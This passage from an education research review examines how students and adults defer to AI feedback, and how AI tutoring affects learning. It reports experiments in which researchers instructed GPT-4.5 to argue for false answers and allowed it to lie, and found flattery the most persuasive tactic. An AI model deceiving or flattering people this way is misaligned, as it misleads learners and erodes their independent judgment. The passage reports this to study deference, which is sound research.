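The two groups had different tasks, which probably explains part of the gap. The Duke students had to judge somebody else's finished solution, knowing it might be wrong. The 2023 students were trying to get through a set of exercises and could move on once they had an answer. A student reading feedback at home is usually in a position more like that of the 2023 students. The Duke problems also tested basic ideas from courses the students had taken or were taking, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the question.

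The more often students used AI, the worse they did at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36). Frequent use may make people less careful, or weaker students may use AI more. A study of 38 people answering four questions can't show which.

Accepting a correct explanation can also leave a student overconfident. During the Virginia Tech lesson, students used an LLM to learn to solve a problem on the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a sound source and a listener move relative to each other. In the problem, the listener moved towards a stationary source. Nearly all the students got it right, and most then rated their understanding of Doppler problems at 7 or more out of 10.

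In the next problem, the source moved and the listener stood still, and the students had only their notes. Most got it wrong, and many seemed confident in their answers. A moving source and a moving listener look like the same problem but need different formulas. If sound travels at 340 metres per second, a listener moving towards the source at 34 metres per second hears a frequency 10% higher. If the source approaches the listener at the same speed, the frequency rises by about 11%, because the moving source squeezes the sound waves together. Many students didn't recognise their mistake until the discussion turned to this difference.

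The LLMs had been right about the first problem, so relying on them was reasonable. But the students had adopted a method without learning when it applies, and because they were confident, they saw no reason to question whether it did. No comparison group learned the method from a textbook or a teacher, and such a group might have made the same mistake.

### Cognitive surrender in adults

The most cited evidence that people follow wrong AI answers comes from outside the classroom. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It contrasts this with offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keep thinking about the rest. Surrender is an extreme form of deference in which the person stops reasoning about the question.

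They ran three experiments with 1,372 adults in a university laboratory and online. Participants answered seven questions designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

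In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with the chat opened it for just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

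The second figure, often rounded to 80%, overstates how gullible people were. Many would have given the same wrong answer anyway, since people working alone got only 45.8% of the questions right. With the faulty AI available, people got 31.5% right, a drop of about 14 points. If the faulty answers harmed only those who opened the chat, which happened on about 53% of these questions, the drop among them was about 27 points. So when people opened the chat, a wrong AI answer probably replaced a right human one about a quarter of the time, and in most other cases the person would have been wrong without it.

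A quarter is still a lot for questions that anyone can check with simple arithmetic. People with the chat were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, versus 65% for people working alone), and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the AI gave more wrong answers.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that AI models tend to get wrong and a model that usually got them wrong. With AI, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

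People seem much less willing to admit ignorance once an AI offers an answer, which is a problem for the idea that beginners can bring the comments they can't confirm to their teacher. However, the conditions were extreme, because almost no course would use a model that was wrong most of the time.

None of these experiments involved school pupils, so the rates shouldn't be applied to them. The adults chose to ask for help with a puzzle that meant little to them, while pupils get comments on their own work, often from the school and sometimes without asking. Pupils may care more about the result, which could make them more careful, but they also know less and are used to believing what school tells them. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, adults with lower scores on a reasoning test followed wrong answers more often, but we can infer little about 12-year-olds from a comparison between adults.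 The safest conclusion is that capable adults defer to wrong answers they could have checked, so we have no good reason to expect that pupils won't. Experiments that plant errors in a study chatbot and then test the students are closer to classroom conditions.

### Why people accept wrong answers

*Fluent explanations.* Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat an AI's fluent, confident answers as authoritative, but they did not vary the wording, so their results can't show how much the wording mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In its first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, said how sure they were of each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and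 allowed it to lie. They warned the students that the model might not always be correct.

In the first conversation, the model argued against correct answers that some students were very sure of. About 61% of these students changed their minds, after conversations averaging little more than a minute. The questions were hard and students were right only about half the time, so their confidence owed a good deal to luck. But the model was about as persuasive overall when arguing for false answers as for true ones, so its arguments did little to help students tell them apart.

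A later experiment compared the effect of conversations with an AI assistant to that of a bare hint that the assistant thinks the answer is A. The conversations were much more persuasive. If people accepted AI answers only because they came from an AI, the hint should have worked about as well, so much of the persuasion must have come from the explanations. Flattery was the strategy most often associated with success, which is worrying given how much praise the Munich comments contained. A feedback tool isn't designed to deceive anyone, but when it makes a mistake, its defense of the mistake may be as fluent as one meant to deceive.

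Readers also seem to pick up an AI's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Deutsch and Oca cite a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in which participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases and often preferred ChatGPT's answers to correct human ones because they were clear and sounded professional. ChatGPT's answers have improved a lot since then, but their clarity and tone are no less persuasive.

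*The effort of checking.* The physics students who blamed deadlines and convenience gave this explanation. When the computing students were asked what worked best with LLMs, only 16 of the 111 strategies they mentioned were "verification", although some students may check without thinking of it as a strategy.

If effort is the main problem, a reward for accuracy should help. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, entered a lottery and learned immediately whether they were right. They still accepted more than half of the wrong AI answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

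Shaw and Nave's experiment gave people the money and the immediate results together, so it can't separate their effects. In the film experiment, money raised accuracy only from 9% to 16%, which suggests that the immediate results may have mattered more in Shaw and Nave's, although the questions were very different. A 30-second limit per question should have discouraged checking, but it hardly changed how often people followed the AI's wrong answers (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). People who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to give another wrong answer when they had the time limit.

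Students seem to defer to AI more when they know less about the subject. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students changed their answers more often on questions they had been less sure of. The Duke students rejected nearly all the wrong solutions to problems from courses they knew. In the earlier studies of student checking, stronger programmers relied on AI more appropriately.

But knowing the subject is not enough to prevent deference when people see the AI's verdict first. Even the experienced tutors in *AI Knows Best?* often accepted a wrong verdict, and everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments knew enough arithmetic to check the price of a bat. Teaching students more about the subject should therefore help most with errors like the one about Spearman's coefficient, and less with errors they could already have caught.

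*Authority borrowed from the teacher or school.* A school can do more about this than about the other explanations because it controls how feedback is labeled. Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built an AI grading tool after returning from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. The tool could send students grades and comments before he had seen them. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026) writes that a student came to him happy about an encouraging comment and had redone and resubmitted the work because of it. Swanson had neither written nor read the comment.

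The comment was accurate and helped the student, but part of its effect came from his belief that his teacher had looked at the work and thought well of it. He would have had the same reason to believe a comment that contained a false explanation. Swanson removed the feature in April 2026 and now reads every grade and comment before it goes out.

*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) suggests that learners work longer when they believe a human wrote their feedback. In the experiment, 148 adults learning to make pictures with code all received comments from Claude Sonnet 4, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human teaching assistant. People who believed the comments came from a human worked 28% longer than people who knew they were getting AI comments after the same delay. But 23 of the 50 people told that a human wrote the comments (46%) didn't believe it. These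 23 wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew the comments came from an AI, and were more likely to skim the comments.

People rated comments with AI labels about as helpful as comments with a human label they believed, which is another reason not to use ratings to predict what students will do. The groups of believers and doubters were small, and because they were self-selected, they may have differed in other ways. The experiment also measured effort, not whether people accepted false comments. Still, it suggests that if a school passes off AI comments as a teacher's, some students will put in more effort and others less. *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* tested the same message under two labels on 282 American college students and likewise found that the human label made the sender seem more invested.

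Labeling feedback as AI-generated may also make students more willing to object to it. Swanson's students will tell him, "The AI got this wrong, I should have full credit," but they won't tell him that he made a mistake. This is one teacher's impression, and his students know that he built the tool and will look at the work again. Students who get AI comments in a large online course may have nobody to object to.

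Labels don't always reduce deference, though. The Greek teachers were more reluctant to correct a harsh mark when the label attributed it to an AI. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who were probably less skilled at arguing than GPT-4.5, so the gap doesn't show that an AI label makes people more trusting.

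### How to tell deference from reasonable trust

Students can reasonably believe feedback that is usually right, since nobody can check everything. Suppose a student answers 60% of true-or-false questions correctly, an AI answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 41 questions out of 100, and a student who always defers to the AI will gain 38 correct answers and lose three. Shaw and Nave likewise say that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational. Even in their first experiment, people who had access to an AI that was wrong about half the time averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone.

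But if the AI is only as accurate as the student on that kind of question, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. So students need some idea of how accurate the AI is to judge how much to trust it, and their trust should change with the evidence. Jones and colleagues tested whether it does, using an adviser that had been either right every time or wrong every time before the last question. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Without outside information, people couldn't tell a reliable adviser from one that was always wrong.

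Students can check AI feedback against outside information when they have a model answer, a program that runs, or a teacher who goes through the homework. Students who get comments on an essay rarely have such information, so even sensible students can't match their trust in the comments to their accuracy.

Seeing the correct answers doesn't always stop students from deferring. Students in the first experiment did see them, and those whose adviser had been wrong all four times judged it to be often wrong and much less reliable. Yet 61% of them still changed their answer to a question they were unsure about on its advice, when about 40% would have switched by chance. This is the same gap between what students say about AI and what they do with its answers.

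We could measure deference in a class by comparing how often students accept right comments with how often they accept wrong ones. The Duke students accepted 79% of the right solutions and 8% of the wrong ones, and Shaw and Nave's participants followed 93% of the right answers they asked for and 80% of the wrong ones. A small gap doesn't prove deference, because it may mean that nobody could have spotted the errors. In Munich, a first-year student could reasonably trust the false comment about Spearman's coefficient, but one who abandoned the correct answer of 0.3021 euros was deferring.

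A fair test of whether students defer to AI feedback would first find out what each student knows, then plant errors only in comments on those points. If a student can explain on Monday why a ball at the top of its flight is accelerating, and on Wednesday accepts a comment that it isn't, they have deferred. Asking why they accepted the comment would add to the test. A student who answers "the velocity is zero, so the acceleration must be too", rather than "the comment says so", has weighed a bad argument and believed it, and needs a lesson in physics more than a warning about AI.

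## What wrong answers and ready-made solutions do to learning

A student who learns from an AI that a ball has no acceleration at the top of its flight will probably repeat the mistake in an exam. Another student may copy out a chatbot's correct explanation, learn nothing and still fail the exam question, because they didn't work out the answer themselves. A more accurate AI would have helped only the first student. Researchers study the first harm by planting errors to see whether people believe them, and the second by letting people practise with an AI and then testing them without it.

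### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 college students and adults learning introductory statistics on a website much like Coursera. Participants worked through practice problems and could ask a chatbot for help at any time. The researchers had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the lesson topic, so the results don't depend on how often any real model is wrong. Participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems with a button on each answer.

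People had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those who encountered none got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. The errors therefore seem to have at least halved the number of problems people got right.

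Participants solved these problems with the chatbot at hand, so some may have typed in its wrong answer without believing it. But Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered self-efficacy, people's belief that they can succeed at a task. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though only a very large difference would explain a gap of 30 points or more.

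Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, but the drop in practice scores was larger for people who knew less statistics beforehand, and for women. Prior knowledge probably matters because some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which gives beginners little protection. The larger drop among women has no obvious explanation and, in a study of this size, may be partly due to chance.

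Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and letting them use one later, when they know the basics and are revising for a test. But the study compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, so it doesn't show whether a teacher should choose an imperfect chatbot over no help at all.

### Feedback that was always wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues made that comparison in mathematics in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly divided 252 learners into four groups, who worked on twelve problems on an online tutoring platform. One group got accurate LLM feedback, another got feedback with errors in half the comments, a third got errors in every comment, and the fourth got no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

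The group with accurate feedback and the group with errors in every comment both improved significantly more than the group with no feedback. The researchers report no such advantage for the group whose comments were wrong half the time. If errors simply misled people, the group that saw the most of them should have done worst.

With about 63 learners in each group, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but it would often miss a smaller one. The half-wrong group may therefore have benefited too, without the trial detecting it. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the always-wrong group's result, although small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

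Learners who got only faulty comments spent significantly longer on the problems than learners who got no feedback, and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and engaged more deeply with the feedback as a result. But the extra time alone may explain their gains, and learners without feedback might have gained as much if something else had kept them working for as long.

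Learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and those who knew more mathematics were better at recognising faulty comments. A learner who finds that the first few comments are all wrong can stop trusting the feedback and work the problems out alone, while one whose comments are wrong half the time has to decide whether to believe each one. This would explain why the half-wrong group did no better than the group without feedback, but the trial is too small to confirm it.

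Students could plausibly learn from mistakes in this way. Nagashima et al. (2026) cite research on erroneous worked examples, which are solutions with a mistake for students to study, as evidence that wrong information doesn't always harm learning. But students doing these exercises usually know there is a mistake to find.

The faulty comments may also have been partly correct. A comment with an error in its last step may still remind a learner how to start. It may also be easy to do better than no feedback. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with none.

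The trial's result on perceived usefulness is unusable because Steinbach and colleagues report it inconsistently. They write in one place that learners found the always-wrong feedback the most useful, and in another that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

The two studies can be reconciled. Li's participants were learning new statistical ideas and missed most of the errors, whereas the mathematics learners could partly check their answers and evidently had some idea that the feedback was bad. An error probably does little lasting damage if the student notices it, and may even lead to some useful thinking. The Munich student whose answer of 0.3021 euros GPT-4 marked as wrong is in that position, while a student who believed the false comment about Spearman's coefficient is more like Li's participants.

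### The school experiment in Turkey

A well-known experiment on the second harm influenced the design of Eedi's tutor. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) describes the experiment and was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, later led the trial of teaching assistants for teachers.

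According to the earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

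The classes differed only in what students could use while practising. Some had their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chat window connected to GPT-4, which was instructed to help with the problem. The rest had a guarded version, whose prompt included the correct solution, common student mistakes and how to respond to them, and an instruction to give hints but never the full solution.

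One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain version would typically solve it on request. The guarded version was instructed to ask what the student had done so far and perhaps what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, it was to point out that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope, which is ⅔.

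| Average score, adjusted for differences between classes | Notes and textbook | Plain chatbot | Guarded chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the guarded one. In the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, a difference of 5.4 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The guardrails removed nearly all of this loss but produced no gain, despite the much higher practice scores.

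Students misjudged the effects in both cases. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the guarded one thought they had done significantly better than they had. Teachers who saw only the practice scores would have made the same mistake.

GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Students may therefore have done worse on the exam because they learned wrong methods from it. To test this, the researchers checked whether students did worse on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. GPT-4's logical errors lowered practice scores but had no significant effect on scores on the matching exam problems.

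The researchers conclude that most students were copying. Arithmetic slips should be easier to catch than faulty reasoning, but both lowered practice scores by about the same amount. The most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer. Students with the guarded version sent more messages and learned over the four sessions to try the problems themselves or ask for help. Even the wrong methods had little lasting effect, probably because students hadn't read them closely enough to learn them.

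The experiment took place in one school, and students took each exam straight after practising, so it can't show what they remembered months later. The guarded version was also more accurate and less likely to give answers, and the design can't fully separate the effects of these two changes.

### Later trials and contrary results

Experiments since then have repeated the basic result with other people and tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had AI help gave up sooner and did worse on later tasks without it. According to the overview *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), these trials had 1,222 participants and an average loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The researchers warn against concluding that AI weakens persistence in every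 kind of task.

The same overview describes a longer study by Barcaui, with 120 people. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. This is one of the few results from more than a few days after the AI help ended, and it suggests that the loss can last.

Ordinary schoolwork shows a similar pattern. In a paper, David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. With generative AI, pupils' homework scores rose by 18% and they spent about a third less time on assignments, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%, PPC Land reports. Because these pupils used AI as they chose, the result is more realistic than a classroom experiment, but other reasons for the fall are harder to rule out. For example, a pupil who starts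 using AI for homework may already be losing interest in school.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform from the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems and settings where students could easily use a chatbot with those where they couldn't, and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. The researchers couldn't observe AI use directly, so they inferred it from these differences. FutureEd notes that the paper doesn't settle how much students use AI for schoolwork or how much it harms them.

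The students who rely most on AI may be the ones most vulnerable to its harms. In the course on mathematical proof described earlier, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* found that students with lower self-efficacy used the AI tools more, and that those who used the chatbot more scored lower on the next exam. Using the chatbot may have caused the low scores, or students who were already struggling may have turned to it. The paper recommends against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor and suggests tools that comment on students' own attempts.

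Some results instead show students learning more with AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also reports a supervised experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The immediate gain was 0.27 standard deviations among 211 students, according to the overview. Pupils in Sierra Leone also learned more maths in classrooms with Gemini, but there the software asked guiding questions and teachers planned the lessons.

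The kind of learning may explain part of the difference. The undergraduates had to understand a topic they had never studied, and an AI that explains new material can save a lot of searching. A teacher had already explained the material to the Turkish students, and their session was for practice. Students lose little by getting an explanation from an AI, but they miss the practice they need when it does the problem for them.

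The kind of help students asked for also seems to matter. Among the undergraduates, the gains lasted for those who had the AI explain ideas and faded for those who had it write text. These students chose how to use the AI (see the overview), so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been stronger or more motivated.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game, scored by the number of discs they held at the end, first with AI advice and later without it. Advice improved their play while they had it but made no reliable difference afterwards, and people who scored higher with advice tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). Those who explained their thinking to the AI on at least 40% of their turns later held 1.78 more discs per game than people who had never had advice. Explaining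 may have helped them, or people who like to explain their moves may simply think harder about the game.

### Whether gains in writing last

Comments on writing can also replace the student's own thinking. In the FeedbackWriter trial, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) found that students wrote better revisions but did no better on the later quiz.

Most of the evidence on AI writing feedback comes from redrafts. No More Marking's *Is AI feedback true but useless?* describes a project in which nearly 9,000 Year 6 pupils (aged 10 and 11) from 211 schools wrote a response to a picture. A couple of weeks later they got a mixture of human and AI feedback and rewrote the piece. The project can't show whether pupils would write a better story next time, because they were improving the text that the comments were about. It also can't show how much the AI contributed, because pupils got human feedback too.

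An experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closer to testing what students learn. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises it, 117 people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people knew afterwards or how well they applied it to new problems. According to records of how they worked, those with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness". With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain or loss in knowledge.

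The essay experiment with undergraduates followed them for a week but tested their knowledge of the topic, not their writing. None of these studies had students write something new without help a month or more later. Until a study does, a school can reasonably expect AI comments to improve the current draft but has little basis for predicting their effect on the next one.

### What better models would change

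A more accurate model should reduce the harm from false feedback even if students get no better at catching errors. In Munich, 7% of GPT-4's comments contained an error. If students noticed 15% of errors, as Li's participants did, they would miss about six false or misleading comments in every hundred. If only 1% of comments were wrong, they would miss fewer than one. Students might grow less careful as errors became rarer, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot, but even students who noticed none would miss only one error in a hundred comments.

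Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, provide some evidence that students' results follow the model's accuracy. Master's students at a German university answered multiple-choice questions in two courses, and some of them were shown GPT-4o's answers and explanations. In the data analysis course, GPT-4o scored 18 out of 20, and students who saw its answers at their first attempt averaged 17.0, compared with 15.9 and 16.2 in the two groups who didn't. In the computer vision course, GPT-4o scored 27 out of 32, below the students' usual level, and students who saw its answers averaged 27.6, compared with 29.3 and 30.3 in the other two groups.

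The researchers suggest that AI answers help students with little prior knowledge and may unsettle those with more. A simpler explanation is that students' scores moved towards the AI's, which was higher in one course and lower in the other. But each group had only 9 to 16 students, and the main statistical analysis found no significant effect in either course.

Stamatakis and colleagues also used 70 questions from the data analysis course to test how much a newer model improves the answers. The table averages the six prompts they tried with and without the lecture slides.

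| Share of questions answered fully correctly | Without lecture slides | With lecture slides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% | 85% |

The older model with the slides did better than the newer one without them. A student who asks a general chatbot about a specialised course may therefore gain more from pasting in the lecture notes than from switching to a newer model.

Greater accuracy would do much less to reduce the harm from ready-made solutions than the harm from wrong answers. In the Turkish results, the estimated loss on an exam problem was 3.5 points out of 100 when GPT-4 always solved the matching practice problem correctly. At their average rates, its logical errors added about 1.2 points and its arithmetic errors about 0.8. The total of 5.5 is very close to the measured loss of 5.4. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the loss would have remained with a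 chatbot that never made a mistake. This split is only a rough guide, because each part is too uncertain on its own to be distinguished from zero.

The same calculation suggests that a flawless plain chatbot would have raised practice scores by about 36 points instead of 14. Homework would then look excellent, and teachers would have even less warning of what students couldn't do alone. GPT-4's wrong answers in 2023 may also have sent a few students back to the problem, which a model that is always right would not do.

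Ready-made solutions can also make wrong answers more harmful. Students who let a chatbot do their practice know less when they next have to judge its feedback, and in Li's study the people with the least prior knowledge lost the most when the chatbot was wrong.

Bastani and colleagues argue that people will still need the skills tested by an exam without AI, even though calculators made long division less important. They say ChatGPT covers a far wider range of skills than a calculator and is much less reliable, so people must be able to check it. They compare it to autopilot, noting that American regulators recommended pilots use autopilot less so that they would keep their ability to fly manually.

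That reply was stronger in 2023, when the chatbot got half of the problems wrong. As models become more reliable, the need to check them becomes a weaker reason to practise. A better reason for a 15-year-old to work out the slope of a line is that next year's mathematics builds on it. A student who has never done it alone will have trouble following the next lesson, whether a person or an AI teaches it.

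## Whether lessons and chatbot design make students check

Students need a way to catch errors in AI feedback. Schools can teach them to check for errors, and software makers can change how a chatbot presents its answers. Most trials of these remedies have involved adults. Many also focus on whether people follow wrong advice less often. That is not enough for students, because a student who stops trusting the AI altogether also ignores its correct comments.

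### A four-minute lesson in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. They randomly gave 19 students the full lesson and 17 only its introduction, which described what ChatGPT can do. The full lesson explained how ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, how to write a good prompt, and where the model goes wrong. It included screenshots of real mistakes, such as one in which ChatGPT had apparently described a statesman as an Olympic wrestler. It warned that ChatGPT sounds sure of itself even when it is wrong, and advised students to ask a question more than once, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere. Students given the full lesson spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it, while the others spent under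 a minute on the introduction.

In October 2024, both groups worked through eight puzzles from the Kangaroo maths competition, written for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students said whether they would use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

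Some of the wrong solutions contained impossible results. In one puzzle, a faulty scale showed the true weight of anything under 1,000 grams and a random number above 1,000 for anything heavier. GPT-4o treated the random numbers as real weights and concluded that one object weighed −200 grams. Nineteen of the 36 students used its answer. In another puzzle, four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but GPT-4o gave one girl's age as 6. Twenty-one students used that answer.

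| What students did with ChatGPT's advice | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The students who read the lesson followed wrong advice about 7 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. They also rejected correct advice about 18 points more often, and that difference was statistically significant. Overall, they were right about whether to follow ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

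Half of ChatGPT's answers in this test were wrong. The lesson would have done more damage with a more accurate chatbot, because students would have had more right answers to reject. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, these figures imply that the lesson would help only with a chatbot that was wrong more than 70% of the time.

The under-reliance figure may be somewhat inflated. The lesson ended with a reminder that ChatGPT "is a tool, not a replacement for thinking", and some students may have declined its answer because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves. This counted as a mistake whenever ChatGPT was right. Those students also couldn't get credit for solving the puzzle, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer, the correct one, from the options.

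Still, there is little sign that the lesson made students think harder. Those who had read it took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide about each answer, compared with 1.64 for the others. Across both groups, students who took longer followed less wrong advice (a correlation of −0.41) but also rejected more right advice (0.35). The people who checked emissions figures in the experiment described earlier showed the same pattern. The lesson group said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so the lesson would have looked like a success if Puppart and Aru had relied on those ratings.

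### Why a warning can change trust without improving judgment

A general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't tell a student whether a particular answer is wrong. Suppose the student rejects an answer when their doubt about it passes some limit. The warning lowers that limit, so the student rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. To get better at telling them apart, the student would have to doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones, which usually takes checking.

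Psychologists separate these two changes with signal detection theory, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies to people who take advice from an AI. *H* is the share of right advice that people follow, and *F* is the share of wrong advice they follow. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong is measured by *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A person who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a *d′* of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

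The formula gives a *d′* of about 0.73 for the Estonian students who read only the introduction and 0.37 for those who read the lesson. If the lesson had made students more suspicious without changing their judgment, we would expect them to follow about 35% of the wrong advice, given how much right advice they rejected, but they followed 49%. The gap may well be due to chance, since the trial is too small to rule out a true drop to 35%. Still, nothing in the trial suggests that judgment improved.

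Puppart and Aru doubt that the students developed a general aversion to ChatGPT, because an aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall a little, and based on the published figures, the true change could be anywhere from a 27-point drop to a 13-point rise. A general aversion is therefore still a reasonable explanation.

Extra suspicion of AI harms students who already ignore good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* classified students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. In 46 of them (14.6%), the student ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly. The student followed the AI to a wrong answer in only 14 (4.4%). The difference may arise because ChatGPT was right more often than it was wrong, but the same is true of most AI feedback that students receive.

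Many AI-literacy lessons nevertheless begin with a general warning. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff of the organisation AI for Education, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The tool spelled Mali "Mail" and labelled Egypt "Sopth". Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children "not to over trust these tools". It probably works for that purpose, but these mistakes are obvious to anyone who can read a map, so they are poor practice for spotting a well-written false claim about Spearman's coefficient.

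Practice on realistic examples may do more. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested how well analysts could tell real photographs from AI-generated images before and after training on 50 generated images and 7 real ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (*d′*) rose by 0.36, and they became hardly more or less inclined to call an image AI-generated, even though most of the training images were. Students may not improve as much, because the analysts were professionals learning to recognise visual flaws, and a false explanation has no flaw as obvious as a hand with six fingers.

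### Longer lessons with school pupils

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop taught pupils how LLMs work and why they fail, and they discussed common problems in LLM answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. None of the practice tasks resembled the later test.

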